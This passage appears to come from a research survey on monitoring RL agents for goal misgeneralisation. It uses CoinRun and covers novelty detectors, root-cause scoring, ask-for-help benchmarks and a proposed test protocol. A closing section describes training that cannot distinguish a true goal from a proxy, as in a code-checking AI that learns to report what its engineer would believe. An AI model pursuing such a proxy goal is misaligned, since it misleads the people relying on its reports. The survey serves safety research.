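Ebtekar and colleagues obtained a more general version by replacing the p-value with randomness deficiency, which measures how much shorter an observation's shortest description is than expected from its probability, so nobody has to choose $\tau$ in advance. They proved that the deficiency of a whole observation is the sum of the deficiencies of its mechanisms, up to a constant. If only one mechanism is anomalous, no variable's marginal deficiency can exceed that mechanism's conditional deficiency by more than a constant.

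These results assume that the mechanisms contain no information about one another or about the inputs they receive. Someone violates this assumption if they pick an ordinary-looking input because it will produce an extreme effect. A trained agent might also violate it, since it reaches its states by optimisation rather than by chance.

No program can compute randomness deficiency exactly, but compression can approximate it. In a small test, Ebtekar and colleagues used a chain of four variables, each adding a random ten-digit number to the one before. They set all but one digit of one random number to zero. None of the four values looked unusual by itself, but they identified the responsible mechanism in all 100 runs using a standard compression algorithm.

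The variable with the highest marginal score isn't always the one whose mechanism changed. An example adapted from the same paper has three variables, in which $X_1$ and both noises have a variance of 1:

$$X_2 = 2X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_3 = X_1 - X_2 + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a fault sets $X_2$ to 6 while $X_1$ and the noise in $X_3$ are 0. Then $X_2$ is 2.7 standard deviations from its mean, and $X_3$ is 3.5 standard deviations from its own. Given $X_1$, however, $X_2$ is 6 standard deviations from its predicted value, while $X_3$ equals the value predicted from its parents. According to *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026), methods that score variables without a graph commonly assume that the root cause has the highest score. Here they would identify $X_3$ as the root cause instead of $X_2$.

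A high conditional score can also come from a misread image. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates such measurement errors from changed mechanisms by checking for effects on downstream variables. A real change can affect other variables, but a misread value doesn't. If the network misreads the coin's position, the character will still earn its reward at the true position. But the two faults can't be told apart when the variable has no effects in the graph and both produce the same range of values. When the agent runs past a coin without touching it, the coin has no visible effects, so the monitor can't tell a moved coin from a misread one.

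The graph may also be wrong. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses high conditional scores as evidence against a proposed graph. For continuous variables, if the graph and the estimated mechanisms are right, the conditional scores of undisturbed variables are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A developer can check this on familiar levels before deployment. Conditional scores are difficult to estimate, especially for a variable with many parents. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) likewise describes them as complex to estimate without assuming a particular form for the mechanisms.

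### Finding changed mechanisms in a batch

Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, developed iLCS, which tests a batch of new observations for changed mechanisms without first recovering the latent variables or their graph. They assume that the latent variables affect one another linearly and that the observations are a fixed linear mixture of these variables. They also assume that each latent variable has its own noise, that the noises are independent of one another, and that each noise has the same distribution in every environment. No two noises may share a distribution, and at most one may be Gaussian.

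The test has three steps:

1. Run independent component analysis on each environment. This produces a matrix in which each row is a formula for calculating one variable's noise from the observations.
2. Match the rows between environments. The analysis returns them in arbitrary order, but a statistic such as the share of noise values between −1 and 1 identifies each noise.
3. Compare the matched rows $M_i$ and $M_i'$. A variable's mechanism has changed if its rows differ by more than a sign.

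The difference between two rows is

$$L_i = \frac{\min \lVert M_i \pm M_i' \rVert_1}{\lVert M_i \rVert_1 + \lVert M_i' \rVert_1}$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute values.

Suppose we observe a level's length and its coin's position directly, both measured from their averages. In the old levels, the coin's position is the length plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the formula for the noise is $2 \times \text{coin} - 2 \times \text{length}$. In the new levels, the coin's position has a standard deviation of 10 and doesn't depend on the length, so the formula is $0.1 \times \text{coin}$. The difference is $3.9/4.1$, or 0.95. The formula for the length's noise is the same in both, so its difference is 0. The test correctly detects that the coin's mechanism changed. In the real CoinRun training levels, however, the coin's placement has no noise, which the assumptions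 exclude.

Even when the assumptions hold, the test needs a lot of data. In one set of simulations with a million samples, it found every changed variable with no false alarms when there were five or ten latent variables. With 40 latent variables, only 61% of the variables it reported had changed, and it missed 40% of the variables that had changed.

Chen, Bello and colleagues also applied it to a 50-item personality questionnaire, assuming five latent traits. Between men and women, the differences were about 0.64 for neuroticism and 0.63 for extraversion, and below 0.08 for the other three traits. Between the United States and the United Kingdom, none exceeded 0.31. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 and considered both results consistent with earlier psychological studies. But questionnaires are much closer to a linear mixture than images are, and the researchers leave nonlinear mixtures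 to future work.

### Dropping features that differ between environments

Other methods don't use the graph, and instead try to remove irrelevant features before measuring novelty. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, called Stylist. It uses the features that a pretrained network computes from each image, and needs training images from at least two environments. For each feature, it measures how much its distribution differs between each pair of environments and averages these differences. It then drops the features with the largest averages and gives the rest to an ordinary novelty detector.

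The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the values, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The researchers tested the method on three collections:

- fMoW contains satellite images of buildings. The detectors trained on four continents and were tested on Australia.
- DomainNet contains pictures of objects in different media, such as paintings and sketches.
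- COCOShift places cut-out objects on landscapes. In the version below, the familiar objects were strongly correlated with certain landscapes.

The table shows the AUROC before and after dropping features. The AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

| Detector | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift |
|---|---|---|---|
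| One-class support vector machine | 46.9 → 54.3 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 52.6 → 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.0 → 60.3 | 50.6 → 50.8 | 79.8 → 85.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, normalised features | 41.9 → 49.9 | 52.5 → 52.8 | 86.2 → 86.2 |

The largest gain, 8 points, only raised a detector from below chance to chance. Better features made more difference than dropping bad ones. With features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, nearest neighbours scored 94.5 on COCOShift before feature selection and 94.9 after.

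The ranking itself was good when the features were cleanly separated. In one test, half of the features came from the object alone and half from the background alone, and the 40% that Stylist ranked as most variable were all background features. It is less clear how the method copes with spurious correlations in the data used for ranking. *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same method, found that these correlations made the results worse, but the later paper found that they made the results better.

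The ranking could be badly wrong for CoinRun. Suppose levels average 60 tiles in one training environment and 80 in the other, with the same spread of lengths and the same mix of backgrounds.

| Feature | Distance between environments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin's position | 20 | Among the first to go |
| Wall's position | 20 | Among the first to go |
| Gap between coin and wall | 0 | Stays |
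| Colour of the sky | 0 | Stays |

Stylist would drop the coin and keep the sky. If the environments differed in their backgrounds instead, it would drop the sky and keep the positions, so the choice of environments determines what it treats as irrelevant.

The monitor needs the gap between the coin and the wall, and the ranking would keep it, but the features may not include it. Training on these levels does not push a network to represent a quantity that never varies, and a network trained on other images may not compute it either.

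Stylist also ranks each feature separately. Suppose the coin-and-flag game had a second training environment in which the flag's position was independent of the coin's. The flag's own distribution would be the same in both environments, so its distance would be 0. Stylist would therefore treat the flag as a stable feature, even though one could tell from the data that it was unreliable.

### Training a detector to ignore the environment

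Instead of dropping features, one can train a network to produce features that don't depend on the environment. In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use an example with three numbers to show what information such features should keep. In every normal observation the first two numbers are equal, and the third identifies the environment. Features that include all three numbers react to every new environment. Features that include only the first number ignore the environment but can't distinguish the normal observation (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). A good detector needs both of the first two numbers. In CoinRun, the first two numbers would be the position of the wall and the position just to the right of the coin, and the third would be the background.

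To encourage this, Carvalho and colleagues add a penalty to the training of an existing detector:

$$\Omega = \sum_{e \ne e'} \text{MMD}\big(p(Z \mid \text{normal}, e),\; p(Z \mid \text{normal}, e')\big)$$

$Z$ stands for the network's features, and $e$ and $e'$ for two environments. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, estimates from samples how far apart two distributions are. The researchers call the result partial conditional invariance, because the penalty compares only normal observations. The training data contain no anomalies, so the features of anomalies may be more sensitive to the environment.

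The penalty was added to six detectors. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the detectors learned what healthy tissue looks like in two or three hospitals and were tested on finding tumours in the others. The penalty raised their AUROC by 2 to 8 points. In a version of Waterbirds, water birds were normal and land birds were anomalies, but only 184 training images had water backgrounds, compared with 3,498 with land. All the test images had water backgrounds. The penalty raised AUROC by 5 to 15 points on these images, close to the detectors' performance on familiar backgrounds.

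Someone has to label the environments and choose the penalty's weight carefully. If the weight is too high, the network can satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same features, which makes detection impossible. Constant features always satisfy the penalty, so the network has to learn the gap between coin and wall from the rest of its training, for example from a requirement to reconstruct the image accurately.

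### Making artificial novelties

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, avoid the need for environment labels by creating their own anomalies:

1. Use Grad-CAM to make an attribution map of an image for a pretrained network. Do the same after a mild change, such as altered colours, and multiply the two maps so that only parts important in both stand out.
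2. Choose a region covering 20% to 50% of the image where the combined map is strongest, and distort it heavily. The result counts as an artificial novelty with a familiar background.
3. Train a final layer on a pretrained network, the teacher, to separate the original images from the distorted ones.
4. Train a new network, the student, to agree with the teacher on original images and disagree on distorted ones. In use, the novelty score is the difference between their outputs.

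The researchers compared the method with ten other detectors on twelve pairs of data sets. The two sets in each pair contained the same kinds of objects in different styles, such as photographs of German streets and street scenes from a video game. On the unfamiliar style, the method had an average AUROC of 76.6, compared with 63.9 for the next best. For the street scenes, it reached 84.2, compared with 70.5. On Waterbirds, however, a detector called Transformaly did better, scoring 79.3 to the method's 74.0.

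Distorting random regions instead of carefully chosen ones lowered performance on unfamiliar styles from 74.0 to 64.5 on Waterbirds and from 87.6 to 78.0 on MVTec AD, a dataset of industrial products with defects.

These artificial novelties are damaged objects, whereas the coin in CoinRun's test levels is intact but in a different place. A detector trained on melted coins might not flag it. One could cut coins out of training images and paste them elsewhere, but that requires knowing that the coin's position matters. The attribution map also shows the features that a network trained to recognise objects uses, which may not be what causes reward.

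### Single frames, levels and windows

A monitor also needs a rule for how many observations to combine before scoring them. In CoinRun, it can't compare the coin's position with the level's length until the end wall comes into view. But in training, a visible coin always had a wall beside it, so the monitor can score the absence of a wall as soon as the coin appears.

A coin that stays visible for 100 frames provides only one observation of the rule that places coins, because the generator applied that rule once. Adding up the scores of all the frames would count the same evidence 100 times, giving an ordinary coin with a score of 2 a total of 200. It is better to score anything fixed at the start of a level once, and to score every frame only for mechanisms with new randomness at each step, such as an enemy's movements.

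Longer windows help detect small changes, but a monitor that decides whether to raise an alarm after every level has many chances to raise a false one. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend e-values for combining evidence in such cases. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under familiar conditions is at most 1. If the levels are independent, the monitor can multiply their e-values, and the probability that the product ever reaches 100 under familiar conditions is at most 1%. However, an e-value is more conservative than a p-value for a single observation.

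### Thresholds for several variables

Monitoring more variables produces more false alarms, even when every score is correct. Suppose a monitor calculates the conditional scores of 20 continuous variables once per level and raises an alarm if any score exceeds 4.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01. In a familiar level, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%.

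Orchard and colleagues describe several ways to combine the scores. Tippett's method uses the highest score, Fisher's method uses the sum, and a binomial test counts how many scores exceed a threshold. The table applies them to familiar levels and to the displaced coin with a conditional score of 14.4, assuming the other 19 mechanisms have not changed.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in 1,000 familiar levels | Chance of catching the coin |
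|---|---|---|
| Any score above 4.6 | 182 | 100% |
| Any score above 7.6 (Tippett) | 10 | 100% |
| Sum above 31.8 (Fisher) | 10 | 61% |
| At least two scores above 4.6 (binomial) | 17 | 17% |

The highest score works best when one mechanism has changed a lot, because ordinary variation in the other scores makes the coin's score hard to detect in the sum, but the sum works better when many mechanisms have changed slightly. If all 20 scores were 2, for example, only about 0.02% of familiar levels would have a sum of 40 or more, whereas about 95% would have a highest score of at least 2.

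These figures assume that the conditional scores are independent. Marginal scores are not, since an unusually long level makes the positions of both the wall and the coin unusual. The p-values must also be accurate far out in the tails. A threshold of 7.6 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0005, so estimating p-values by counting familiar levels requires about 2,000 levels to observe one such case on average. With fewer levels, the threshold relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

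### Nonlinear rescaling

Many detectors use probability density as their score and raise an alarm where it is low. This is a problem for variables that are identifiable only up to a nonlinear rescaling, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make clear. If an invertible function $f$ rescales a variable, its density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

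Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density, although the observations are the same.

Suppose a coin's height $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2h$, so low coins are rare. One network might recover $h$, and others might recover $h^2$ or $h^4$.

| Recovered variable | Density for a coin at $h = 0.1$ | Density for a coin at $h = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
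| $h$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $h^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

The first monitor scores the low coin as unusual and the third scores it as completely normal, even though all three have perfect density models. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable rescaling can make the density of nearly any continuous distribution uniform, in any number of dimensions. They also show that testing whether an observation's density is typical, rather than whether it is low, doesn't help. Using a p-value isn't enough either. If $\tau$ ranks observations by how low their density is, the low coin's score is 4.6 for $h$ and 0.01 for $h^4$.

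For a single variable, a score based on rank avoids the problem. Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of familiar values below $x$, and let the p-value be twice the smaller of $F(x)$ and $1 - F(x)$. The low coin then has a score of 3.9 on all three scales, because increasing functions preserve order and decreasing ones only reverse it. But the monitor can no longer detect a value that falls in an empty region between two common values.

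Some mixing between variables also leaves the conditional version of this score unchanged. In the three-variable chain that Ng, Xie and colleagues tested, the estimate of $Z_3$ also depended on its parent $Z_2$. When $Z_2$ is held fixed, that estimate is a rescaled $Z_3$, so the conditional score stays the same, but the marginal score may change.

When only a whole block of variables is identifiable, its coordinates are arbitrary, so ranks don't help. A ratio of two densities still works because changing the coordinates rescales both densities by the same factor, which cancels, as it did for the platform's height. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish familiar levels from levels with displaced coins can estimate this ratio, but someone must first decide which displaced coins to show it.

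## Testing whether a detector notices the shift that matters

A direct way to test a novelty detector is to run it in CoinRun with the coin in an unusual place. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) ran this test with an agent that could ask for help. A good detector should trigger a request for help when the displaced coin comes into view.

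### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weak agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The expert, a stand-in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin at random positions. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels where the coin's position was also random. At every step, a rule determined whether the agent asked for help, and if it did, the expert chose the action for that step.

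An agent that asks at every step is simply the expert, so the researchers compared rules at equal request rates, meaning the percentage of steps with a request. Five of the rules used the weak agent's own uncertainty about what to do. Its network gives each possible action a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities, from which the agent draws its action. The agent asks for help if

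- the highest probability is low,
- the highest logit is low,
- the probability of the action it drew is low,
- the logit of the action it drew is low, or
- the entropy of the probabilities, $-\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$, is high.

Two other rules used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere. It scores an observation's novelty by its distance from the sphere's centre. One rule applied Deep SVDD to the raw images, and the other applied it to the weak agent's features, the activations in the second-to-last layer of its policy network. The thresholds for all seven rules came from the range of scores in the standard levels.

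The agent collected more coins with any of these rules than without help. The five uncertainty rules performed about equally well. Deep SVDD did barely better than these when given images and clearly better when given features. But an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at each step did significantly better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as Deep SVDD.

The timing of the requests helps explain this. Under the uncertainty rules, the agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that this gave the expert more chances to guide the agent before it made a mistake. Deep SVDD with features also produced requests throughout the level, but they found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the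 coin.

The request rates support the same conclusion. If a threshold is set so that 20% of steps in the standard levels fall below it, a shift that makes the agent less certain should push the request rate above 20%. In the levels with displaced coins, each such threshold produced almost exactly the rate it was set for. The agent was therefore uncertain roughly as often as in the standard levels, though the comparison isn't exact because the expert's help also changed the agent's path.

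A higher score with help is weak evidence that a detector works, because the expert's actions can raise the score regardless of what prompted the request. Agents also collect some displaced coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

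### Policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on levels with displaced coins. At each step, these policies chose whether the weak agent or the expert would act. One received the image and the other the weak agent's features. A real monitor couldn't learn this way, because nobody would have the shifted levels in advance. Both policies did far better than all the other rules, and even better than the expert playing alone.

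| Input to the comparison policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The images therefore contain enough information to detect the displaced coin, and Deep SVDD failed to use it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Deep SVDD learns only from familiar levels, so nothing in its training gives those pixels more weight than the others.

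The policy with features asked for help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this worked well without any information about the coin.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that receives only these features can detect a displaced coin. Let $\phi$ be the function that computes the features and $S$ any novelty score:

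$$\phi(\text{image with coin}) = \phi(\text{image without coin}) \;\Rightarrow\; S(\phi(\text{image with coin})) = S(\phi(\text{image without coin}))$$

The evidence for this inference is indirect, since it comes from the behaviour of the comparison policy. Asking near ledges earned a high reward, so the policy had little to gain from using information about the coin, even if the features contained some. The two request rates are also inconclusive, because they could differ either because the features encode the coin or because images with a coin tend to come from different parts of a level. The coin could also be represented in an earlier layer of the network. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained did respond slightly to a visible coin, so some part of their networks must have encoded it.

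A more direct check is to erase the coin from an image and measure how much the features change, or to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is visible. If the classifier succeeds, a better detector might be able to use the same features.

The general concern applies even if the features retain some information about the coin. In the standard levels, an agent that runs to the end earns no extra reward by also representing the coin. That makes it the least likely to have the features that would trigger an alarm, even though it needs one most. An agent that follows the coin has to represent it but doesn't need the alarm.

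A monitor should therefore receive the original observations, or variables from a separately trained object detector, and not only the agent's features. Trinh and colleagues blame PPO for ignoring whatever is not immediately relevant to reward, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one game. But a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports the practical advice. In 15 of its 19 tasks, similar comparison policies did better when they received the observations than when they received only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in simple grid worlds, where an agent's features probably contain most of the relevant information.

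### Confidence and spurious backgrounds

Image classifiers have a related problem, and researchers have varied the strength of the spurious correlation directly. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows water birds on water and land birds on land. They then tested whether a novelty score could detect two kinds of images without birds. The first kind showed only water or land, so it contained the spurious correlate but not the cause of the label. The second kind, such as pictures of numbers, was unrelated to the training images.

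They measured the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. They chose a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images as familiar, then calculated the share of novel images it also accepted. These false positives are missed alarms, and the same threshold gives false alarms on the other 5% of familiar images. The columns below show the share of training birds that were on the matching background. At 50%, the background carries no information about the bird.

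| Novel images | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land without a bird | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| Scenes from the iSUN collection | 19.69% | 43.22% | 57.40% |
| Scenes from the LSUN collection | 22.60% | 43.30% | 52.68% |
| Pictures of numbers | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |

The increase in the first row, from 59.89% to 74.39%, is modest evidence by itself, because each figure is an average of four training runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. It is more convincing because missed alarms also increased for the other three kinds of images. But the score missed most of the empty landscapes even when there was no correlation, so the spurious correlation made an existing weakness worse.

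The background misled the classifiers, which on average labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as water birds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as land birds. Ming and colleagues found something similar with photographs of faces. They trained classifiers to recognise grey hair using data in which 82.9% of the people with grey hair were men, and the classifiers labelled 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

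These results are for the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's logits into one number. Ming and colleagues also compared scores based on a network's outputs with scores based on its features. The table shows missed alarms for classifiers trained on images in which 70% of birds appeared on the matching background.

| Score | Based on | Water or land without a bird | Unrelated images |
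|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Outputs | 74.68% | 47.53% |
| ODIN, a refinement of the highest probability | Outputs | 77.25% | 34.06% |
| Energy | Outputs | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 69.35% | 0.80% |
| Gram matrices, which compare correlations between features | Features | 58.25% | 0.65% |

Features made it easy to detect unrelated images, but even the best score missed more than half of the empty landscapes. For bald men, the energy score missed the fewest images, at 71.28%, compared with 78.75% for the Mahalanobis distance and 81.21% for Gram matrices. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that features work better in some settings. Features are therefore a reasonable first choice, but their advantage is least reliable when a novel image contains a familiar correlate. Likewise, features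 beat uncertainty rules in CoinRun but did not reveal the coin.

Ming and colleagues also explain mathematically why high confidence is a poor sign of familiarity. They use the same kind of model as Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which a classifier can appear invariant while relying on a combination $z$ of the varying features. Now take an input whose stable features say nothing about the label. If both labels are equally common, the classifier gives the first label the probability

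$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta z}}$$

where the constant $\beta$ depends on how strongly $z$ was related to the label in training. With $\beta = 1$ and $z = 2.3$, the classifier is 99% confident, although the input contains nothing but background. A classifier that used only the stable features would give each label a probability of 50%.

An empty lake is like an end wall with no coin, because the correlate appears without the cause. But CoinRun's test levels still contain a coin somewhere else, so the equivalent in Waterbirds is a water bird on land. Ming and colleagues didn't count such images as novel, and when only 70% of training birds match their background, the training images already include water birds on land. Their results therefore don't show how well these scores would detect a combination that never occurred in training.

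### What the benchmarks leave out

The 19 tasks of Danesh, Trinh and colleagues belong to a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, which Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented in its final form as *YRC-Bench*. It includes grid worlds, Procgen games and robot tasks. In the earlier version, each request reduces the reward for that step:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}$$

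$\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for getting help. The researchers tested 23 methods at several values of $\alpha$ and combined each method's results into one number. No method was best in more than three of the 19 tasks. In several tasks, asking for help at random again did better than more sophisticated methods.

Because the agent can't practise with the expert or see the test tasks beforehand, the researchers trained a weaker copy of the agent and let it ask the original for help in familiar tasks. They then used the threshold that worked best there in the real test. This is useful when an agent fails because it lacks skill, but a threshold tuned to catch clumsy play may not catch an agent that skilfully runs past the coin.

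Danesh and colleagues include CoinRun, but their training and test levels differ in difficulty, not in the rule for placing the coin. The other tasks mainly test whether a skill transfers, for example to a larger grid or to objects with new colours and shapes. A method could do well on the benchmark without detecting a decoupling.

*OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, measures detection directly. Mittag and colleagues use one trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft and observes eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt. One of nine faults begins at step 166 of 500, and eight detectors score every step. The faults include noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and gradual changes in the physics.

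One of these, called a correlation break, sounds like a decoupling. It shuffles the values of some of the eight readings over time, so each reading keeps its usual distribution but no longer matches the others. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on this fault, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But unlike a displaced coin, a shuffled reading jumps about from one step to the next, which is easy to detect without comparing it with anything else. The researchers also shuffled the readings only after the run, so the agent never had to act on them.

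The benchmark is more useful for showing how a detector can appear better than it is. When Mittag and colleagues scored fault-free runs and labelled the later steps as abnormal, one detector had an AUROC of 0.812 because its scores tended to rise during a run. After they corrected for this by comparing abnormal steps with normal steps at the same point in a run, the detector's average AUROC over the nine faults fell from 0.901 to 0.539. The same mistake would be easy to make in CoinRun, where the end wall comes into view only late in a level.

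A detector can also separate normal from abnormal steps well but raise the alarm too late. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, compares each new state with predictions from the previous state and action. It took an average of 271.9 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Another detector, which uses statistics of recent steps, had a lower average AUROC of 0.839 but took 49.2 steps.

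No fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* separates a cause of reward from a correlate, and the published results don't include images. Earlier benchmarks have a similar gap. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that add noise to observations or change the strength of gravity. The paper adds noise that is correlated over time, like the errors from a smudged camera lens, and reports that leading detectors failed to identify it. It also divides anomalies into sensory ones, which change what the agent observes, and semantic ones, which change how the world responds to the agent's actions. Moving the coin doesn't change the physics, so under these definitions it could only be a sensory anomaly, like a smudged lens.

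### A test protocol

A better test would change one thing at a time, which is easy with a level generator. The test needs two agents, because the right alarm depends on what an agent follows. One trains on standard levels and learns to run right. The other trains with coins at random positions and learns to follow the coin. A swap test should confirm that each has learned what it was meant to. Both then play six sets of levels, built from the same seeds so that the levels match in everything else:

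| Set of levels | What differs from training | Agent that runs right | Agent that follows the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Only the seeds | No alarm | No alarm |
| New background | The artwork behind the level | No alarm | No alarm |
| Changed correlate | The end wall has a new colour, but the coin is still beside it | No alarm | No alarm |
| Changed cause | The coin is further right than in any training level, and the end wall moves with it | Alarm | Alarm |
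| Decoupled | The coin is away from the end | Alarm | No alarm |
| Decoupled, new background | Both changes together | Alarm | No alarm |

Moving only the coin would separate it from the wall, so the fourth set moves both. As in the coin-and-flag game, new values of the cause justify an alarm for both agents. The other entries assume that the agents cope with the new colours and artwork. The test should also record the agents' rewards, because a new background that makes an agent fail deserves an alarm.

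The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit the detector to a separate collection of standard levels. Choose the threshold from these levels alone, for example so that 5% of them raise at least one alarm.
2. Run each agent on at least 1,000 levels from each set without giving it any help. With 1,000 levels, a false alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.
3. In the decoupled levels, record when the coin first comes into view and when the agent leaves it behind. Count a detection only if the first alarm falls between these two moments. An alarm before the coin is visible can't be a response to it, and an alarm at the end wall is too late.
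4. Report the detections and false alarms for each set separately. Also report how often the coin never came into view, since no detector could have raised the alarm in time in those levels.
5. Repeat everything, including the swap tests, with agents from several training runs.

Averaging over the sets would hide the most important result. A detector that raises an alarm in 60% of decoupled levels and 5% of familiar ones does not distinguish decoupling from a new background if it also raises one in 60% of levels where only the background is new. A detector built to ignore changes of style, like that of Mirzaei and colleagues, might fail in the opposite way, passing the second set but failing the fifth.

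The detector should also be compared with random alarms. Suppose a level lasts 100 steps and the coin is in view for 30 of them before the agent leaves it behind. A rule that raises an alarm at random on 10% of steps has a 96% chance of raising one during those 30 steps, but it also raises a false alarm in almost every familiar level. If the rate is lowered so that only 5% of familiar levels have a false alarm, the chance of an alarm during those 30 steps falls to about 1.5%. A detector with the same false alarm rate has to raise an alarm during those steps clearly more often than this.

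A stricter comparison is to randomly reassign the detector's alarm times to other levels. This keeps the number of alarms and any tendency to raise them late in a level, but breaks their connection with the coin. If the shuffled alarms fall between the two moments as often as the real ones do, the detector isn't responding to the coin.

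## What to do when training cannot tell cause from correlate

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the training data can't distinguish them. A detector may still detect when the coin and the flag no longer appear together. But someone then has to decide which one the agent should follow, or prepare the agent for the separation before deployment.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

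*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem precisely. It describes the agent's surroundings with a causal model and treats each distribution shift as an intervention on that model. Let $U$ be the training reward and $\tilde U$ another reward. Training is ambiguous between the two if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The rewards needn't be equal. In the coin-and-flag game, training is ambiguous between a reward of 10 points for stopping at the coin and a reward of 3 points for stopping at the flag, because the only way to maximise either is to stop where both objects are.

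A second definition concerns situations outside training. $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$. The reward for the flag meets this condition, because a flag-follower succeeds in only 10% of the levels where the two positions are independent.

The lemma combines the two definitions. Suppose training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, and the training procedure may produce any agent that is optimal for $U$ under the training distributions. Then the procedure may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations.

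The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ during training, so the procedure may produce it. It is still optimal for $\tilde U$ under the distribution where the rewards diverge, and therefore does very badly on $U$ there.

The lemma doesn't give a probability for this outcome. It also depends heavily on the condition that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of the optimal agents. Friedl and colleagues call such a procedure indifferent. Requiring a higher training score wouldn't help, because the coin-follower and the flag-follower both have perfect scores. Other information could help:

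- **Rewards from a situation where the goals disagree.** These remove the ambiguity itself.
- **Knowledge of which goals the procedure favours.** In the mazes of Brown and Young, for example, reversing two training stages could significantly change an agent's preferences if the two goals shared a feature. But a procedure may favour the wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun.
- **Feedback on something other than behaviour.** Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that examine a network's internal workings. A developer might reject an agent whose network doesn't represent the coin. People's reasons and gaze can also add information that the rewards lack.

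Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to AI systems that answer questions. In one example, a system learns to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, training doesn't distinguish the goal of reporting whether the code works from the goal of reporting what the engineer would think. The two goals call for different answers when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, because any system that is optimal in training must reproduce them. Asking a person can therefore settle which goal is right only when the person can tell the difference.

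### Keeping two reward hypotheses

One response to ambiguity is to keep several reward functions that fit the training data and look for situations where they disagree. ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, takes this approach. Concept extrapolation means extending the concepts an agent learned in training safely to new environments. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes a test of ACE on displaced coins:

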